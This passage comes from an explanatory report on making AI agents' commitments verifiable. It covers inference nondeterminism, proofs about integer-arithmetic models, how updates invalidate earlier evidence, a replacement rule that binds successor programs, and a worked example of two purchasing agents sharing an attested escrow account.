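If the companies can find someone they both trust with the weights, that person could run the agent again and compare the replies. But even the same agent often gives a different result when rerun. Because computers round numbers, the order of additions affects the result. In the earlier example with 10¹⁶, subtracting before adding 1 would have given 1 instead of 0. *Vosti* (2026) explains that GPU software chooses the order according to the size and shape of the work. These depend partly on how many other customers' requests the server is handling.

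The differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The rest of the reply then builds on a different token. So a mismatch might mean that the provider cheated, or only that its server was busier than the verifier's. Agents that simulate each other have the same problem, because the simulation may cooperate when the original defects.

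In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab showed how to keep the order of additions the same whatever else the server is doing. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but the server handled about 61.5% less work. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing exact repeatability could slow down everything processed alongside it, cutting total output by 56%. It proposes generating all tokens at full speed. For requests that need repeatability, the server then checks the tokens in a fixed way and redoes any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a standard shape. The server can then keep using most of its fast operations, because they already give the same result for a token wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape.

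These methods make one setup repeatable. *DiFR* notes that identical models also give different results on different types of hardware, and that an exact match is possible only on a fixed setup. This is a problem for large providers that use several types of hardware. In a company video transcribed by the programmer Willison, the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says that Claude runs on four families of chips. To let others repeat an agent's decisions, a provider would have to record which setup the agent ran on or keep the agent on a single setup.

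Solberg's system and FlashProve avoid the problem by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. However, the whole-number version is a slightly different model. Solberg's version of the main test model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. On two standard benchmarks, the whole-number versions of two newer models came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so most of the disagreements probably do little harm. But a proof about the whole-number version applies only if the company serves that version to its customers.

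Song tries to prove the original arithmetic instead, allowing for rounding. So far this has taken 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights, less than a fiftieth the size of Solberg's.

### What an update does to an earlier guarantee

The frequent changes to an agent's model, instructions, memory and tools affect some kinds of evidence and leave others intact.

| Change | Fingerprint of the weights | Earlier tests of the agent | Proof about a separate payment layer |
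|---|---|---|---|
| New model or fine-tune | No longer matches | May no longer apply | Still holds |
| New instructions or memory | Still matches | May no longer apply | Still holds |
| New tool that can pay directly | Still matches | May no longer apply | Still true, but the agent can go around the layer |
| New version of the layer | Still matches | May no longer apply | Needs a new proof |

A fine-tune is brief extra training, often on examples from one company's business. It changes the fingerprint even if the agent behaves almost exactly as before, and nobody can tell from the two fingerprints how much the behaviour changed. Making a new fingerprint for use in proofs is fairly quick. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a model with 32 billion weights would take a little over an hour, and one with a trillion about a day and a half. Replacing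 the lost evidence about behaviour takes much longer, because somebody has to repeat the tests.

For ordinary code, AI can now produce new proofs roughly as fast as new versions are released. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes an AI prover that settled two theorems about a small function on consecutive days. People still had to write the specifications, and the team lost time because its tools required different versions of Lean. At the other extreme, Anthropic's agents needed 11 days for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If an agent had a new version every 60 days and each proof took 11 days, it would lack a current proof 18% of the time. That would be a nuisance, but a team that needed a person-year to repair its proof, as happened once with seL4, would never catch up.

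An agent's memory may change several times a minute, which is too fast for any prover to produce a new proof after each change. A lasting guarantee must therefore hold whatever the memory contains, as a proof about a payment layer can.

### Binding a successor

An agent that makes a promise for a year will probably not be running the same software when the year ends. Its owner can sign an ordinary contract that covers later versions, if there is a court that will enforce it. The agent can also act through a program that controls its own replacement:

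```
to replace this program with program N:
    check a proof that N keeps the spending limit
    check a proof that N contains this same replacement rule
    if both are valid, send the account's secret key to N
    otherwise, refuse
```

Without the second check, N could keep the limit itself but let its owner install a third program that ignores it. With both checks, each version keeps the limit and imposes the same conditions on the next, so the limit survives any number of updates. The old program also needs an attestation report from the new machine to confirm that it is sending the key to N.

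The rule makes mistakes hard to correct, because a new version must satisfy the old specification even if that specification was wrong. A sensible form of the rule would allow an exception when both parties to the agreement approve it. The rule also can't stop the owner from switching the program off and starting a new agent that has promised nothing. The rule binds a successor only because the program holds something the successor needs, in this case the key to the account.

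### Two buyers with a joint account

A hotel group and a hospital group both buy bed linen, and a mill offers them a much better price if they order €100,000 worth together. Each has a purchasing agent, built by a different company on a different model. Each worries that the other will back out after the mill has started work, or spend the shared money on something else. The agents agree that money may leave a joint account only for an order that both have signed, with half the cost charged to each company and never more than €100,000 in total. They could then proceed like this:

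1. The hotel group's developer supplies a program of a few hundred lines that enforces the rule, with a proof.
2. Each agent looks for gaps in the specification, runs its own checkers on the proof, compiles the source code and notes the measurement.
3. A data-centre company that neither group controls starts the program. Each agent sends a random number and checks the attestation report that comes back.
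4. A bank opens an account that obeys only the secret key created inside the program, and each group pays in €50,000.
5. Both agents sign the order, and the program pays the mill.

Ondras's verified handshake is close to this design.

The data centre could shut the program down and restart it with an old copy of its records, from before it had spent anything. The attestation report would show nothing wrong, because the right program would be running, but the program would have no record of its earlier payments. Here the damage is limited because the account never holds more than €100,000. If the companies topped it up every month, somebody outside the data centre would have to keep a running total of the payments. The data centre could also leave the program switched off, so the bank should have instructions to return the money after, say, 30 days.

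| | What each agent has verified | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The program pays only for orders that both agents have signed, up to the limit | The rule covers everything that its owner cares about |
| The proof | Its own checkers accepted the proof | The checkers and the mathematical model of the processor are correct |
| The machine | A genuine chip reported this program | The manufacturer has kept its keys safe, and nobody has tampered with the machine |
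| The money | The program created the key that controls the account | The bank will obey that key and no other |
| The other agent | It signed the order | It has no secret arrangement with the mill |
| The linen | Nothing | The mill will deliver what it promised |

Neither agent has verified anything about the other's weights, instructions or memory, and this rule doesn't require them to. The hotel group can replace its model the next day without affecting the guarantee. The new model might sign orders that the old one would have refused, but the hospital group's agent can still refuse to sign them.

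The companies would need a proof of inference only if they had agreed that a particular tested model must approve each order. For a model and input of the size Solberg tested, the proof would add about 6 cents and two minutes to each signature.
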